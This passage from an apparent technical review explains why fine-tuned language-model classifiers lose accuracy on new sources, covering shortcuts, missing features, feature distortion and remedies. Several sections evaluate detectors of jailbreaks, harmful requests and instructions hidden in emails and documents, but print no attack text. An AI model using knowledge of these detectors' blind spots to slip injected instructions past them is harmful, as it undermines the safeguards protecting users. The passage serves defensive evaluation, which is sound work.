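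Fomin tested whether the classifier used information that identifies the dataset by removing from the activations the 16 directions that best identified it, then retraining. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, though it should have risen if these directions had carried only misleading information. The effect varied between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one dataset of attacks and falling by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset thus seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

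Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed the average AUC on datasets containing both classes only from 0.867 to 0.866. For Gemma, removing 22 shortcut features raised accuracy on left-out datasets by only 0.7 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO. Other features may carry the same information, so these results are stronger evidence against the individual features Fomin identified as the cause of the gap than against shortcuts in general.

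Another of Fomin's results weakens the link. Reading the features at the final token of the prompt, instead of the last token of the user's message, raised the share of shortcuts from 30% to 46%, but it also raised the average AUC from 0.867 to 0.904. This appears to be the AUC on left-out datasets. If so, the classifier with more shortcuts did better on new data.

These percentages come from linear classifiers. A fine-tuned LLM has no single coefficient for each feature, but the same idea still works. A developer can train the classifier with and without a dataset and measure how much a suspected feature, such as an email header, changes the predicted probability in each version. If the effect is equally large in both, it doesn't depend on that dataset.

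### What feature attribution showed in the phishing filter

Bobe and colleagues looked for shortcuts by asking which words had led their Gemma filter to its answers. They used SHAP, which gives each token in a text a share of the credit for the prediction. For an email with n tokens, let v(S) be the filter's probability of spam when it sees only the tokens in the set S. The credit for token f is

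φ(f) = sum over all S without f of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with f) − v(S)]

The last bracket is how much adding f to S changes the probability, and the factor in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the tokens could be added.

An invented email contains two words, "free" and "security". The filter gives a spam probability of 0.5 with neither word, 0.8 with "free" alone, 0.2 with "security" alone, and 0.3 with both. Adding "free" raises the probability by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.2. The credit for "security" is the average of −0.3 and −0.5, or −0.4. The two credits add up to −0.2, which is the change from 0.5 to 0.3. Real emails have far too many word combinations to try, so Bobe and colleagues used an approximation that treats groups of tokens together.

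Bobe and colleagues give the example of a SearchSecurity newsletter that the dataset labels as spam but Gemma classified as legitimate. The terms "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". From cases like this, they conclude that Gemma had learned to treat the formal style of Enron's business emails as a sign of legitimacy, and they call this rule the direct cause of Gemma's main type of failure.

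The attributions are a reason to suspect such a rule, but they don't establish it, because they only show which words in this newsletter affected the prediction. "Security" and "Industry News" reflect the newsletter's topic as much as its style, so Gemma may have been responding to either. Rewriting the newsletter casually while keeping its topic would help show which. If Gemma still classified the casual version as legitimate, formal style would be an unlikely cause.

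The attributions also can't show where the rule came from. This Gemma had trained on all three collections, including SpamAssassin's newsletters, and not just on Enron's formal emails. The untuned Gemma might already treat "Security" as a sign of legitimate mail. Running SHAP on the untuned model would test that, and retraining with formal spam added would test whether the training data was responsible.

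It's also unclear how many errors the rule explains, because an analyst chose the examples and inspected them one by one. Bobe and colleagues say that the filter's main failure is missing spam in professional-looking emails, but judging by the datasets' labels, nearly all its confident errors were legitimate emails marked as spam. The newsletter's label is also doubtful, since a subscriber wouldn't call it spam.

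Bobe and colleagues suggest a second shortcut, that the filter may have learned to associate instructions with legitimate mail. They prompted Gemma to look for hidden text meant to manipulate a language model, and it flagged 242 of 6,622 Enron emails. Many of these were forwarded jokes and chain letters, with phrases such as "forward this to 10 friends". But Gemma flagged a larger share of the newer phishing collection (7%, compared with 4% of the Enron emails), and the researchers didn't test their explanation by retraining the filter without the flagged emails.

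Bobe and colleagues also examined Gemma's attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which tokens draw information from which others. They compared a legitimate email with a version that contained one added warning sign, such as a generic greeting. In one head, "Dear Valued Customer" became strongly linked to "Action Required" in the subject line. They describe such results as direct causal evidence that fine-tuning had built specialised detectors. But to show that a head affects the answer, they would need to switch it off and see whether the predictions change. They would also need to compare it with the same head in the untuned model to show that fine-tuning created it.

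### Features that are missing from the new texts

A classifier can also lose accuracy because the features it relies on don't occur in the new texts. It then has little evidence for choosing a label, whereas a shortcut that does occur there leads it to the wrong one.

Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, describes an example from a competition to tell AI-written solutions to problems from human ones. All the training problems were mathematical, but 84% of the test set came from other fields, mostly business. Condrey measured how often each feature occurred in the two sets:

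| Feature | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| "Final Answer" marker | 93.6% | 0% |
| Tag around the reasoning | 99.3% | 0% |
| Answer in a box | 99.0% | 29.3% |
| Share of words used only once (can be computed) | 100% | 100% |

The training figures for the first three features presumably cover only AI-written solutions, since a marker found in nearly every text could hardly separate the two classes. A classifier trained on this data can learn to label solutions without the marker as human-written. No solution in the test set has the marker, so a classifier using this rule would label all of them as human-written.

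Condrey's first classifier, built from decision trees, had an F1 of 0.97 on the validation data and 0.69 on the test data. Condrey then removed five features that never occurred in the test data and added seven measures of vocabulary. The test score stayed at 0.69, but the validation score fell to 0.886, so the five removed features explain much of why it had been so high.

Condrey argues that a feature's robustness depends on whether it still occurs in the new data, rather than on how well it separates the classes in training. The vocabulary measures can be computed for any text, yet they raised the validation score by 0.172 and the test score by only 0.009. So besides occurring in the new data, a feature must still differ between the classes. Condrey devised the theory after seeing these results and presents it as a hypothesis.

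In another of the competition's tasks, recognising unsafe reasoning, the score of a fine-tuned language model, XLM-RoBERTa, fell from 0.834 on validation to 0.448 on the test. Condrey says that the model with the best validation score did worst on the test, but two other listed systems scored lower, at 0.350 and 0.362. The test texts were also much shorter and in more than 15 languages, so missing features were only one of several possible causes of the drop.

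A fine-tuned LLM has no explicit list of features, but a tester can find the words, markers and formats most strongly associated with each label in the training data and count how often they occur in the new texts. If they are as common in the new texts as in the training data, missing features can't explain the drop in accuracy.

If the suspected shortcut words are rare in the new source, the next step is to delete them from the held-out texts and run the classifier again. Suppose accuracy is 95% on the held-out texts and 70% on the new source. If deleting the words lowers held-out accuracy to 72%, their absence could explain most of the drop on the new source. If accuracy only falls to 94%, the classifier didn't rely on them, and the cause must be something else. Deleting the same number of unrelated words from another copy of the held-out texts shows how much accuracy falls when any words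 are removed.

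## Causes in training: what fine-tuning does to the model

Differing labels, shortcuts and missing features are properties of the data. The training procedure can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on new sources, if fine-tuning makes the model worse at something it already did well after pretraining.

### How training can distort useful features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains how fine-tuning could cause this loss of accuracy when developers add a new output layer. The new layer starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor. Full fine-tuning reduces the errors by changing the output layer and the layers below it at the same time. The lower layers change mainly for inputs like the training examples, and the output layer adapts to the changed features. Other inputs still produce roughly their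 old features, which the adapted output layer does not classify correctly.

A small linear model shows each step. Suppose a sentiment classifier receives two counts. The first, x₁, counts phrases of praise common in appliance reviews, such as "works perfectly". The second, x₂, counts phrases of praise found only in reviews of novels, such as "couldn't put it down". The pretrained part of the model computes one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1 because both kinds of phrase are praise. The output layer is a single number v, and the score is vh. The correct score is 2 for each phrase of praise, and a score below zero means a negative review.

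The developer trains only on appliance reviews, so x₂ is always 0. For a review with one phrase of praise, the squared error is (2 − vb₁)², and each small training step changes the three numbers in proportion to

- (2 − vb₁)b₁ for v
- (2 − vb₁)v for b₁
- (2 − vb₁)v × 0 = 0 for b₂

So b₂ never changes. If the developer trains only the output layer, b₁ doesn't change either, and v moves to 2. The classifier then scores both kinds of praise correctly.

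In full fine-tuning, v and b₁ move together. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value, and training stops when vb₁ = 2. These two conditions determine where each run ends:

| Training | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Final v | Score for appliance praise | Score for novel praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything, starting from v = 0 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
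| Everything, starting from v = −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

All three classifiers make no errors on appliance reviews. The second scores praise for novels too low, and the third classifies it as criticism. In the third, v starts at −2, and training reverses the feature for appliance praise instead of correcting v, while the feature for novel praise keeps its original sign. This case is extreme, because real output layers usually start with small weights.

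Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because in the second run v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2, the value needed for novel praise. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models with many inputs and features, full fine-tuning can leave some error on new data at every step of training. This happens when the pretrained features are good, the output layer starts far from its best value, and the new data includes directions absent from the training data.

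They propose training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. In practice, pretrained features are imperfect, and the second stage can still improve them for the task.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten OOD test sets, all of them images. For example, they trained a classifier on sketches and tested it on photographs and paintings.

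| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer alone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was 2 points better than training the output layer alone on ID data and 7 points worse on OOD data. Most of the OOD gap came from three of the ten sets, where full fine-tuning was 18 to 24 points behind. On the other seven, the average difference was about 1 point. Full fine-tuning did better on the two sets built to imitate the original data closely. It also did better, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues repeated one test with a pretrained model whose features were worse. Both exceptions fit the theory, which applies only when the pretrained features are good and the data changes a lot.

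They also tested the theory's claim about early stopping. Even when they used the OOD test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

The direct measurements of the features are less convincing. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The linear theory predicts that the ID features would move farther, but not that the OOD features would move almost as far. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001, so it protected the original features.

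These comparisons are between training methods. Training only the output layer also uses the labelled examples, so full fine-tuning could be less accurate than that method on new data and still be more accurate than the untuned model.

### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, trained RoBERTa-base on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on 1,000 texts each from DynaSent, SemEval and SST-5. They report that training the output layer first, then fine-tuning the whole model, did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

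Even on in-distribution data, accuracy didn't always improve. Over five runs, average accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.5% on SST-2 but fell from 88.1% to 87.6% on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset.

Kumar and colleagues had emphasised that the method protects features because the output layer is already nearly right when full fine-tuning begins, which leaves smaller errors to correct. Tomihari and Sato found a second reason, which is that training the output layer by itself makes its weights much larger. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, the overall size of the weights grew from 0.8 to 31, whereas ordinary fine-tuning barely changed it. When the output weights are large, a small change in a feature has a large effect on the score, so fine-tuning doesn't have to change the features as much.

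A classifier fine-tuned with LoRA can still start with a random output layer. When Tomihari and Sato combined LoRA with a new output layer, the model scored 50.92% on SST-2 and 68.38% on MRPC in all five runs, most likely because it gave every text the same label. Training the output layer before applying LoRA raised these scores to 94.2% and 87.8%. The random starting weights may not be the only cause of the difference, because Tomihari and Sato tuned the learning rate for the two-stage version but took the rate for LoRA alone from earlier work.

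Classifiers that answer with a label word use the model's original output layer, which already contains weights for words such as "spam", so they don't need a randomly initialized layer. If the untuned model labels most texts correctly, those weights suit its features reasonably well, and training should distort the features less.

LoRA usually freezes that output layer too. In the small example, suppose v is fixed at 1.5. Training raises b₁ to 1.33, which corrects the score for appliance praise, but the score for novel praise stays at 1.5, its value before fine-tuning. Freezing the output layer therefore leaves predictions unchanged in directions that training never covered. Real texts overlap more than those in the example. A tweet and a product review share many words, so training on one will affect predictions on the other.

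### Label words, LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* tests these choices more directly, using Ettin, a pair of 400-million-parameter models pretrained on the same data. One is an encoder, like BERT, and the other is a decoder, like Llama. The researchers trained both on about 29,000 prompts from Aegis 2.0, labelled safe or unsafe.

They then tested the classifiers on WildJailbreak, which consists of synthetic prompts, many of them disguised attacks; on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users; and on OR-Bench's harmless prompts that look harmful. Every column of the table except the last gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. In the last column, lower is better. The fine-tuned scores are averages over 15 seeds, or nine for the versions with a reason.

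| Model | Training | Aegis 2.0 (ID) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | None | 48.0% | 47.0% | 43.4% | 28.8% |
| Decoder | LoRA, new output layer | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder | LoRA, label word | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Decoder | LoRA, label word and reason | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
| Decoder | Full, new output layer | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
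| Decoder | Full, label word | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% |
| Decoder | Full, label word and reason | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% |
| Encoder | None | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 1.5% |
| Encoder | LoRA, new output layer | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder | Full, new output layer | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Prompted only | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

On WildJailbreak and ToxicChat, the label-word versions were ahead by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Their lead should be larger if the random output layer is a major cause of the OOD loss. This is only weak evidence against feature distortion, because the untuned decoder was no better than guessing, so its original output layer wasn't a good starting point for this task either. The label-word versions also received only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, half as many as the others, and most of the disguised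 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak are longer than that.

LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on Aegis 2.0, WildJailbreak and ToxicChat in every pair trained on labels alone. Much of its disadvantage on the original data came from its learning rate. When the researchers tried six rates for each method on the encoder, LoRA's validation score was 83.6% at the rate they had originally used and 86.3% to 86.9% at lower ones. Full fine-tuning's score varied much less. At each method's best rate, LoRA scored 84.4% on the Aegis test set and full fine-tuning scored 84.1%, a difference within the 2-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

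The OOD scores in the table come from the original learning rates, so they may understate what LoRA can do on new data. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* likewise lists sensitivity to the learning rate as a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato's theory also gives a reason to expect similar results from the two methods, because in a linear approximation of training, LoRA's updates affect predictions in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning's, apart from a scale factor that depends on LoRA's settings.

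Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its label helped much more. With LoRA, it raised accuracy by 13 points on WildJailbreak and 8 on ToxicChat, and more than halved the share of harmless prompts flagged. The label comes before the reason, so the reason can't influence it at test time. The benefit must therefore come from how the extra text changes the weights during training.

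To find out why the reasons helped, the researchers replaced them in the training data. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain on the original data, so length alone wasn't enough. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons taken from any prompt kept 42%. The content of a reason matters, though even a mismatched one helps. Ministral wrote the reasons after seeing the correct labels, so the decoder may also have learned something from a model 20 times its size. The LoRA version without reasons was trained with too high a learning rate, which probably exaggerates the gain.

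None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs instead of on example answers, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would preserve more of the original model's abilities.

### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

Developers usually choose among training methods by their ID accuracy, so it matters how well that predicts accuracy on new data. One way to find out is to train many classifiers on the same dataset and plot each as a point, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a straight line, then

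predicted OOD accuracy = a + s × ID accuracy

where s is the slope and a is a constant. Suppose that a = 20 and s = 0.5, with accuracies in percent. A classifier with 80% ID accuracy should score 60% on the new data, and one with 90% should score 65%. The better classifier has the larger drop, 25 points instead of 20, although it makes fewer mistakes on both datasets. This happens whenever the slope is below 1.

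Effective robustness is a classifier's vertical distance from the line:

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

Here are four invented classifiers compared with that line:

| Classifier | ID accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop, in points | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 65% | 65% | 25 | 0 |
| D | 90% | 72% | 65% | 18 | +7 |
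| E | 70% | 56% | 55% | 14 | +1 |
| F | 95% | 66% | 67.5% | 29 | −1.5 |

E has the smallest drop, but mostly because its ID accuracy is low. Only D does much better on new data than expected from its ID accuracy. F has negative effective robustness but is more accurate than C on new data, so a developer choosing a classifier still needs to compare OOD accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues' two-stage method improved effective robustness. It raised average ID accuracy by only 0.6 points but average OOD accuracy by almost 10 points, far more than the typical linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy would predict from such a small ID gain.

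Effective robustness depends on which classifiers define the line, and a line fitted to one pair of datasets can't be used for another pair. A model that saw the OOD test set in pretraining will appear above the line without being more robust.

### The curves in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues made such plots for their BOSS benchmark, which covers sentiment, toxicity, NLI, finding names in text and answering questions from a passage. They describe three shapes.

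In most plots, OOD accuracy rises in a straight line with ID accuracy. This held for finding names, for two of the three toxicity sets, and for sentiment, where the plots contain two such lines. The lines are usually less steep than the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so the drop from ID to OOD accuracy grows as classifiers improve.

In question answering, OOD performance rises slowly at first and faster after a turning point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts that help only on the original data early in training, and acquire more general skills later.

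The NLI plots are V-shaped. Yuan and colleagues think that a moderately able model becomes good at a distracting task, such as spotting shared words, and that a stronger model learns to ignore that task.

The V may partly reflect how often models give each answer. On ContractNLI, one of the three OOD sets, untuned T5-3B and the instruction-trained T0-3B both scored exactly 46.29%. This suggests that both models gave the same answer every time, and that this answer is correct for 46.29% of the pairs. A model that starts there can lose accuracy by starting to use the other labels. On ANLI, the plotted scores range from about 28% to 38%, around the 33% expected from guessing, so the V there reflects small differences among classifiers that all do poorly.

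AdvCivil, the set of altered toxic comments, is the only dataset that fits none of the three shapes. OOD accuracy on it falls as ID accuracy rises, and class frequencies alone could explain this.

To see how, take a classifier that ignores the text and answers "benign" with probability q. About 92% of Civil Comments are benign, compared with 62% of Implicit Hate and 18% of AdvCivil, so its expected accuracies are

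- Civil Comments: 8 + 84q
- Implicit Hate: 38 + 24q
- AdvCivil: 82 − 64q

As q rises from 0 to 1, accuracy on Civil Comments rises from 8% to 92%. Plotting accuracy on Implicit Hate against accuracy on Civil Comments gives a shallow rising line that crosses the diagonal at 50%, while accuracy on AdvCivil gives a falling line. Yuan and colleagues describe the same two patterns in their plots. Real classifiers do learn from the text, but we would need plots of balanced accuracy to see how much of each line reflects that learning.

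The fitted lines also look tidier than the underlying results because Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand. Within one task and model family, the lines are decent evidence that better ID accuracy usually comes with better OOD accuracy, but they are a poor basis for comparing families. The fine-tuned Llama 2, for example, led on Amazon reviews and came last on tweets.

### Is the new data simply harder?

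A sceptic could accept all the measured drops and still deny that fine-tuning does any special harm. On this view the new texts are harder or follow different labelling rules, so any model would do worse on them. The results that Yuan and colleagues give for an untuned model, the same model after fine-tuning, and a prompted one provide some support for this:

| Test set | T5-3B, untuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
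|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID for sentiment) | 84.55% | 90.63% | 85.63% |
| DynaSent | 33.63% | 51.11% | 74.46% |
| SemEval | 34.27% | 50.93% | 68.33% |
| SST | 37.68% | 74.13% | 77.04% |
| MNLI (ID for NLI) | 35.44% | 90.64% | 68.78% |
| ANLI | 33.53% | 45.97% | 46.84% |
| WANLI | 37.16% | 65.16% | 48.95% |

Fine-tuning raised T5-3B's accuracy on all five of these new datasets, by 12 to 36 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no fine-tuning on these tasks, also scored lower on each new dataset than on its original counterpart. Its average drop was 12 points on the three sentiment sets and 21 on the two NLI sets. So some of the drop occurs without task-specific fine-tuning, although differences in class frequencies may account for part of it.

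But harder data can't explain everything in the table. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the fine-tuned T5-3B by 23 points on DynaSent and 17 on SemEval, so most of those texts have labels that a model can predict. Unless the answers were in GPT-3.5 Turbo's pretraining data, the T5 classifier's low scores must come partly from what it had or hadn't learned. On WANLI, however, the fine-tuned model was 16 points ahead.

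The results for prompt safety are similar. The prompted Ministral scored about the same on WildJailbreak as on Aegis 2.0, while every fine-tuned Ettin model scored at least 12 points lower on WildJailbreak, so WildJailbreak isn't harder for all models. Both untuned versions of Ettin were close to guessing on every set, so fine-tuning hadn't removed an ability they already had. The fully fine-tuned encoder's accuracy dropped by 15 points and the untuned encoder's by almost none, but the fine-tuned encoder was still 19 points more accurate on WildJailbreak.

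T5-3B and Ettin were weak at these tasks before fine-tuning, so training could easily improve them. The sceptic's case is weaker for models that start out strong. Stacey and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on photo captions lowered their accuracy on hard NLI sets by 5 and 11 points respectively. The test sets were the same before and after fine-tuning, so their difficulty can't explain the loss. This is clear evidence that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy outside the training distribution, though it doesn't show that distorted features caused the loss.

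Feature distortion also can't explain every drop in accuracy. Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts did much worse on datasets left out of training, even though the language model's own weights never changed.

A developer can check for distortion by training two classifiers on the same examples, one with full fine-tuning and one with only a new output layer on the frozen model, and testing both on the new source. If the fully fine-tuned classifier scores 95% on the original data and 70% on the new source, while the frozen one scores 92% and 78%, fine-tuning the lower layers has lowered accuracy on the new source by about 8 points, and distortion is a plausible cause. If the frozen one also scores 70% on the new source, changes to the lower layers are probably not the main problem, and relabelling a sample or looking for shortcuts is a better use of time.

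## Reducing the drop

The remedy depends on what caused the drop. For example, if most of the drop comes from outputs that can't be parsed as labels, using the model's scores for the label words to choose a label fixes the problem at almost no cost, and retraining would waste money. Other causes need more work, and some have no reliable known remedy.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

If only the class frequencies have changed, the developer can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining. The developer multiplies each label's probability by the label's frequency in the new source, divides it by the label's frequency in the training data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

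The appliance-review classifier was trained on reviews that were 80% positive and now runs on an inbox where 20% of messages are positive. It gives one message a 70% probability of being positive. The correction gives 0.7 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.175 for positive and 0.3 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.2 for negative. After rescaling the two values to sum to 1, the message has a 13% probability of being positive, so its label changes to negative.

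A random sample of 200 labelled messages is enough to estimate the new class frequencies to within about 6 points. The correction assumes that messages within each class look as they did in training and that the original probabilities are accurate. It does little for an overconfident classifier, since a wrong probability of 99.9% would only fall to 98.4%.

### Prompting a general model instead

If fine-tuning has made the model worse on the new source, the developer can prompt a general model instead. Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on BOSS in 2023. *Bridging Distribution Gap via Semantic Rewriting with LLMs to Enhance OOD Robustness* (Madine, 2024) used samples from the same four sentiment datasets, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative texts. The first three rows of the table come from BOSS and the last three from Madine's samples.

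| Model | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SST | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.94% | 47.38% | 75.16% | 49.90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 85.63% | 74.46% | 77.04% | 68.33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted with Amazon examples | 87.75% | 77.18% | 75.07% | 65.26% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.64% | 63.79% | 58.45% | 40.21% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 74.22% | 66.77% | 70.96% | 62.00% |
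| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 78.55% | 63.55% | 72.06% | 63.66% |

In both studies, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the alternative on Amazon reviews but much lower on tweets. GPT-3.5 was 27 points ahead of T5-large on DynaSent. The score of Madine's RoBERTa fell by 42 points between Amazon and SemEval. Both samples had the same class frequencies, so a change in frequencies can't explain that drop.

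Prompted models aren't always more accurate than trained classifiers on new data. On Implicit Hate, GPT-3.5 scored 52.69% and the fine-tuned T5 scored 62.29%. Fomin compared a prompted Llama 3.1 8B with a classifier trained on the same model's activations, testing the classifier only on datasets left out of its training. The prompted model caught more of the direct requests for harmful content (85.8% against 69.7%) and flagged fewer benign prompts. But it caught only 7.1% of the instructions hidden in emails and documents, while the classifier caught 66.7%.

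Llama caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, depending on which of four versions of the classification prompt it was given. The version that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, and it also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts. The best usable version included three examples and caught 46.0% while flagging 3.5% of benign prompts. The trained classifier caught 68.2% at about the same rate of false alarms. With a fifth version, which asked for reasoning first, Llama never produced a readable answer on the attacks.

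These models are all old, but in 2025 Stacey and colleagues found the same pattern with newer ones on hard NLI datasets, where untuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat their fine-tuned versions. Current models are stronger still, but a stronger model can be a better starting point for fine-tuning too, so the older results aren't enough to tell which approach is better now. A developer can find out by testing a current model on a few hundred labelled texts from the new source.

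A large general model usually costs more per text than a small fine-tuned one, and using a commercial service means sending it the texts. A developer who has to fine-tune can train a new output layer first and then the whole model, which may reduce the damage to pretrained features.

### Training on more sources

Training on several sources can weaken shortcuts that work in only one of them. If the word "refund" marks complaints in one shop's reviews but appears in praise in another's, a classifier trained on both is less likely to rely on it.

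Fomin found that training on one of two similar collections of harmful requests raised detection in the other from 45% to 71%. Training on more benign sources also reduced false positives. The classifier flagged 9.5% of prompts from five benign datasets when it had trained on none of them, and 5.8% when it had trained on all but the one being tested.

But a related source can be too different to help, and can even lower accuracy. The average for harmful requests combines two very different results: the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench with HarmBench in its training data, but only 42.8% of HarmBench with AdvBench in its training data. On LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the two other datasets of hidden instructions from training.

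Results on other tasks are equally mixed. Adding sources didn't make Shen and colleagues' AI-text detectors reliable on a benchmark they hadn't seen, and Bobe and colleagues never tested their combined phishing filters on mail from an unseen collection.

A larger model didn't make up for missing sources either. Fomin's classifier scored 83.0% on left-out datasets with Llama 3.3 70B and about 82.9% with Llama 3.1 8B, when the 8B result was weighted for the same mix of texts.

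The most promising data to add to the training set comes from sources that resemble the intended use and contain every class. If a source contains only one class, the model can learn to predict that class by recognising the source. Labelling rules also differ between sources, so the developer must translate each new source's labels into the existing scheme. To test whether a new source helps, the developer can hold out one dataset at a time, train on the others with and without the new source, and compare accuracy on the held-out dataset.

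### Robust training methods

Researchers have proposed many changes to the training procedure that should discourage shortcuts or make a classifier less sensitive to small changes. Yuan and colleagues tested five of them on BOSS:

- EDA adds altered copies of the training texts, made by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words.
- FreeLB makes small changes to the word vectors during training.
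- Focal loss multiplies the usual loss for an example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss and one at p = 0.5 keeps 25%, so training concentrates on the harder examples.
- Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability slightly below 100% for the correct label.
- The ensemble method trains the classifier alongside a weaker model that relies on known shortcuts, so that the classifier learns what the weaker model misses.

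The table gives average accuracy on the OOD sets. The toxicity average covers ToxiGen and Implicit Hate but excludes AdvCivil because its class frequencies are unusual.

| Training method | Sentiment | Toxicity | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.5% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| EDA | 56.7% | – | 42.4% |
| FreeLB | 57.5% | 65.1% | 46.9% |
| Focal loss | 57.7% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Label smoothing | 56.6% | 65.3% | 46.2% |
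| Ensemble | 53.4% | 63.2% | 23.6% |

(EDA's toxicity scores match those of plain fine-tuning to the second decimal on every dataset. This is probably a copying mistake, so the table omits them.)

No method beat plain fine-tuning by more than 1.4 points on any task. Yuan and colleagues give only one score per method and dataset, so gains this small could be due to chance. The NLI gains come almost entirely from ContractNLI, where a model that always gives the same answer can score 46.29%. Plain fine-tuning scored 37.06% there and FreeLB 40.94%, so FreeLB may have gained only by choosing the most common answer more often.

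Fomin tried seven fixes on the malicious prompt classifiers. One was domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to identify the source dataset from the first one's features, while the first is trained to make this harder. Average accuracy on left-out datasets rose by 0.4 points, but it rose by 13 points on one dataset and fell by 9 on another. Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results across random seeds.

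Four of the other fixes changed how much each example counted in training. Weighting every dataset equally lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and a milder version lowered it by 0.5. Balancing the kinds of attack lowered it by 0.8, and balancing the classes made almost no difference. The remaining two fixes, described earlier, removed information that identified the dataset. One lowered accuracy by 1.75 points and the other raised it by 0.7.

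These effects are very small compared with the losses of up to 25 points on individual datasets. Reweighting can't add information about a source missing from the training data, and removing features that identify the dataset can also remove signs of an attack. Fomin's classifiers use activations from a frozen model, so domain-adversarial training might have a larger effect in full fine-tuning, where it can change the language model's features.

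### Training on altered text

If typos or rewording cause the loss, the developer can add altered copies of the training texts and keep their labels. The classifier then learns to give the same answer to both versions.

The most systematic evidence comes from code generation. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026), Liu, Foundjem and colleagues altered characters, words and sentences in descriptions of programming problems. They fine-tuned six models separately on one unaltered dataset and 32 altered ones, then tested the resulting 198 models on two sets of Python problems.

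Training on altered descriptions usually reduced the loss on altered test problems by around 4% to 6%. It also usually lowered the share of problems the models solved on the first attempt by around 1% to 3%, compared with fine-tuning on unaltered descriptions. A developer whose users rarely make typos could therefore lose more than they gain.

It's unclear how well these figures carry over to classifiers. A program has to satisfy every detail of a description, but a sentiment classifier can often miss a word and still be right. EDA, which is closer to classification, cut accuracy on held-out MNLI examples from 89.40% to 65.57%. Deleting or swapping words can easily change whether one sentence follows from another, so many altered pairs probably had the wrong label.

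Training on altered copies of texts takes little work, since a program can produce them, and it does not make the classifier slower to run. It does not help with texts that differ from the training data in topic or labelling rules. In the BOSS benchmark, EDA, which makes random word edits, lowered sentiment accuracy by 1.0 point on DynaSent and 1.9 points on SemEval.

### Cleaning the instruction

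Errors in a prompt's instruction are easier to fix than errors in users' texts. Agrawal and colleagues searched for the typos and word replacements that did the most damage to an instruction. They then gave a language model the damaged instruction and examples of repaired ones, and asked it to restore the original. In one version, the model repeated this until the instruction stopped changing, up to a limit of five times.

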